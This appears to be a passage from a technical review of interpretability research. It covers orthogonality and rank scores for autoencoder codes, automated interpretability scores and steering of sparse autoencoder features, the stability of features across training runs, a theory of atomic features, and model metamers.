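None of the models had an explicit orthogonality penalty. The closest comparison is between the two plain autoencoders, because the variational one adds independent noise, which favours orthogonal effects. People solved more questions with the variational version on both synthetic datasets but hardly more on digits. The noise also changes how much information the code holds, so even the synthetic results are only indirect evidence that orthogonality helped.

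The other 60 participants in the synthetic study did a simpler task, judging from sample pictures whether a hidden latent variable was low, medium or high. For Sinelines, one version of this task ranked the models in the wrong order, with 81% correct answers for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. The autoencoder's samples varied so little that people could match them by eye and score well without understanding what the variable did. With the true factors, "low" and "high" were hard to tell apart for phase, because a wave with a phase near zero looks almost the same as one shifted by nearly a full cycle.

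### What helps a classifier may not help a person

*Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* takes usefulness as its standard and asks which properties of a code predict it. For each true factor, the method trains networks to predict the factor from the code while removing one direction at a time, starting with the direction that matters least. Each direction gets a weight for how much the prediction suffers without it. The orthogonality score for two factors is then

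1 − Σ √(αₗβₘ) ⟨bₗ, cₘ⟩², summed over all pairs of directions,

where the first factor has directions bₗ with weights αₗ and the second has directions cₘ with weights βₘ. If each factor depends on a single direction, the score is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 at a right angle, 0.75 at 60 degrees and 0 when the directions coincide. A companion score for rank is 1 if a factor uses one direction and 0 if it uses every direction equally.

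A code that stores balance and volume gets the maximum on both scores. Apart from scaling, the flute's level is their sum and the cello's is their difference, so each instrument has one direction in the code and the two directions are at right angles. The same code would get zero on MIG, because balance and volume carry equal amounts of information about the flute.

The researchers calculated these scores for 2,160 variational autoencoders on six datasets, then trained three kinds of model to predict the true factors from the codes. The table gives the correlation between each score and prediction performance, averaged over the six types of autoencoder.

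| Model that predicts the factors | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Orthogonality | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Small neural network | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Orthogonality predicted the performance of logistic regression and the neural network much better than DCI or MIG did. Both models first take weighted sums of the coordinates, so they can undo a rotation of the axes. A random forest tests one coordinate at a time, such as whether the third is above 0.5, and DCI predicted its performance more reliably than orthogonality did.

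A person who moves one slider at a time is more like the random forest than like logistic regression, which could handle the diagonal sliders that confused Ross and colleagues' participant without difficulty. According to the paper, anyone with some access to the true factors can rotate an orthogonal code until it lines up with them, but people usually want to interpret a model because they do not have a list of those factors. The targets in the prediction task are also the same factors that generated the data, so the task is close to recovery and its results do not show that orthogonal codes help with other tasks.

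### Scoring features with a language model

A sparse autoencoder for a language model can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check, so researchers automate the work. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. A judge, which can be the same model, then uses the description to predict which new texts activate the feature. The *automated interpretability score* is the share of correct predictions, so a judge that is right about 12 of 14 texts gives a score of 0.86.

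The score measures how well a short description predicts when a feature is active, not whether the language model uses the feature or whether another training run would find it. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders produce plausible descriptions even for a language model with random weights.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether the score predicts usefulness for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. A judge gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero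 if any rating is zero.

Wang and colleagues then compared every pair of autoencoders to see whether the more interpretable one also steered better. It did in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. This corresponds to a Kendall's rank coefficient (the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree) of 0.30. The coefficient was highest, at 0.54, for autoencoders with about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative for the two least sparse groups.

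Choosing the right features mattered more. Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the language model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. They found almost no relation between an autoencoder's interpretability and its percentage gain from this selection, and concluded that interpretability is irrelevant for the features that steer best. The result does not establish this, because a percentage gain depends on the starting score. An autoencoder that already steered well could gain little and still steer best.

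Orthogonality penalties also seem to affect the two measures differently. In the name-swapping test, edits took effect more often under the strongest penalty, but Miller and colleagues report that interpretability scores stayed similar to those without a penalty. This suggests that the penalty changed the effect of editing the features without making them easier to describe.

Having fewer features could produce the same pattern. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalised the squared size of the weights instead of the overlap between atoms. The share of successful steering attempts rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, while the distribution of interpretability scores hardly changed. The mean absolute cosine between active atoms also hardly changed, going from 0.043 to 0.042, but the number of usable features fell from 16,384 to 1,699.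 Jedryszek and Crook attribute the better steering to this pruning, which may also have helped in the name-swapping test.

The doubling is less impressive than it sounds. The steering test included all 300 features sampled from the ordinary autoencoder but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised one, because the other 115 had no valid description. Counting those 115 as failures would lower the penalised autoencoder's success rate to 8.0%.

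### Agreement between training runs

A feature that appears in only one training run may reflect the random starting weights more than the language model. Paulo and Belrose measured agreement by pairing the features of two sparse autoencoders one to one, maximising the average cosine between partners. They counted a feature as shared if matching by reading vector and matching by atom gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7. Their lowest agreement was 30%, for Llama 3 8B. For a smaller model, Pythia 160M, two runs shared 42% of their features. Across nine runs on that model, about 35% of a typical run's features appeared in no other run.

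Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders with an ordinary sparsity penalty than for TopK autoencoders.

Features that recurred in more runs had higher interpretability scores on average. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same with 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, where perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones. But a feature with a good description can still be unstable. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, but the other run had no similar feature.

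Nor does stability guarantee meaning, since PCA can return the same unrecognisable mixtures every time.

### Whether stable atomic features exist

Because runs disagree, some researchers doubt that a language model has one true set of features. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (ICML 2026) assumes that one exists and derives consequences that experiments can check. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) set out the mathematics in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K atoms from a fixed dictionary and that the data contain a wide enough variety of combinations. They prove that any other dictionary that describes the data exactly needs longer descriptions or more atoms, unless some of its descriptions are at least twice as long.

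The theorem requires that no small group of atoms comes close to cancelling out, but the atoms need not be orthogonal. Formally, ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where D holds the atoms and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Two unit-length atoms 60 degrees apart meet this condition with γ = 0.7, since the shortest combination of them with ‖v‖ = 1 has length 0.71. "Dog" and "wolf" could therefore both be atoms without any change to their angle.

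A dictionary too small to hold every atom should contain the most common ones, and larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the atoms in a 4,096-atom dictionary had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text had between 26% and 59% of their atoms in common, while PCA on the same collections produced at most 15% of axes in common.

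General features also recovered as dictionaries grew. A feature for words that start with "a" lost accuracy at medium sizes, as more specific features took over, and regained it at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more active features, so too tight a limit may have caused it.

This is good evidence that many common features do not depend on the dictionary's size or the exact training data. It is consistent with the low agreement between random seeds, because large dictionaries contain many rare features and the theory guarantees recovery only for common ones. The ICML paper also reports features shared between the two embedding models, so a quirk of one model could not explain them.

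### Whether orthogonality raises agreement

Orthogonality could plausibly help where one feature implies another. Suppose that "corgi" is active only when "dog" is, with atoms c and d of length one. The activations do not determine the atom for "corgi", because for any positive λ,

z₁d + z₂c = (z₁ + λz₂)d + z₂(c − λd).

Both sides give the same vector, and both features are active on the same texts, but the second atom differs. An orthogonality penalty favours λ = ⟨c, d⟩, if this is positive, because it makes the two atoms perpendicular. Two runs that differed only in λ would then learn the same second atom. The penalty would not change the texts that activate the feature, which a person would look at to understand it.

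Simon and colleagues' experiments with flows on synthetic data show that the penalty can increase agreement between runs when its assumptions hold, because runs that recover the same true factors necessarily agree. However, the relevant studies of sparse autoencoders on language models did not test an orthogonality penalty across several seeds, and some of their results suggest the opposite.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how crowded each atom is by averaging its cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable feature and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. They had expected isolated atoms to recur more often, since a crowded region seems to leave more room for rotation. They also compared activations to check that crowded features were not just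 matching some nearby direction. Matched features responded to the same tokens, while the next-closest candidates did not.

One proposed explanation is that crowded regions hold important concepts that every run has to represent. OrtSAE's penalty is strongest for atoms with close neighbours, so it most affects the kind of feature that tends to recur across runs. The penalty would not necessarily make these features less stable, because they may recur due to the importance of their concepts and not the crowding itself.

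Some changes to training have raised agreement between seeds without an orthogonality penalty. Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty increased the share of usable features that recurred under Paulo and Belrose's strict definition from below 2% to about 35%. At the sparsest setting, it did so while barely changing overlap. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's reading vector to its atom by requiring their inner product to be 1, which also made dictionaries from different seeds more similar. These results suggest that much of the disagreement comes from features that serve little purpose and from reading vectors that can drift away from their atoms. A penalty on the angles between atoms does not directly address either cause.

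### Pictures and sounds that only a network confuses

An invariance penalty raises the opposite question of whether a feature is unaffected by changes that people notice. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A *model metamer* is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen layer of a network. The researchers made each metamer by adjusting noise with gradient descent until its activations matched those of a photograph or a speech recording. They then asked people to name the object or word in the metamer.

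If a network ignored only what people ignore, its metamers would look or sound like the originals, or at least like the same kind of thing. Metamers from early layers were mostly recognisable, but those from late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people, in both vision and hearing, even though the network treated them as the original object or word. Several of the vision models had learned without labels by matching transformed versions of the same picture, so training for invariance had not prevented the problem.

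Training on inputs with small changes designed to fool the network made the metamers easier to recognise but did not close the gap. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. Each network had apparently learned some invariances that people and other networks do not share and that its task did not require.

The Fourier magnitudes in the audio example have the same flaw to a lesser degree, since they ignore the order of two clicks as well as their timing. A feature that measures a picture's average brightness is perfectly invariant to quarter turns, but it has the same value for a picture of a cup and a plain grey square of the right shade.

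An invariance penalty covers only the transformations chosen for it. These must leave the concept unchanged for people, as moderate rotations do for a cup, but that alone does not guarantee that a feature will be easier to understand. Adding more transformations can make the feature harder to understand if some of them change the concept, as turning a six into a nine does. Researchers also need to look for unwanted invariances after training.

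Researchers could use metamers to test whether a single attribute is named correctly. They could start from noise, adjust it until the "wheel" attribute has the value it has for a photograph of a wheel, and ask people what they see. Many different pictures will give the same value, so the result need not resemble the photograph. But if people cannot find a wheel in any of these pictures, "wheel" is the wrong name for the attribute.
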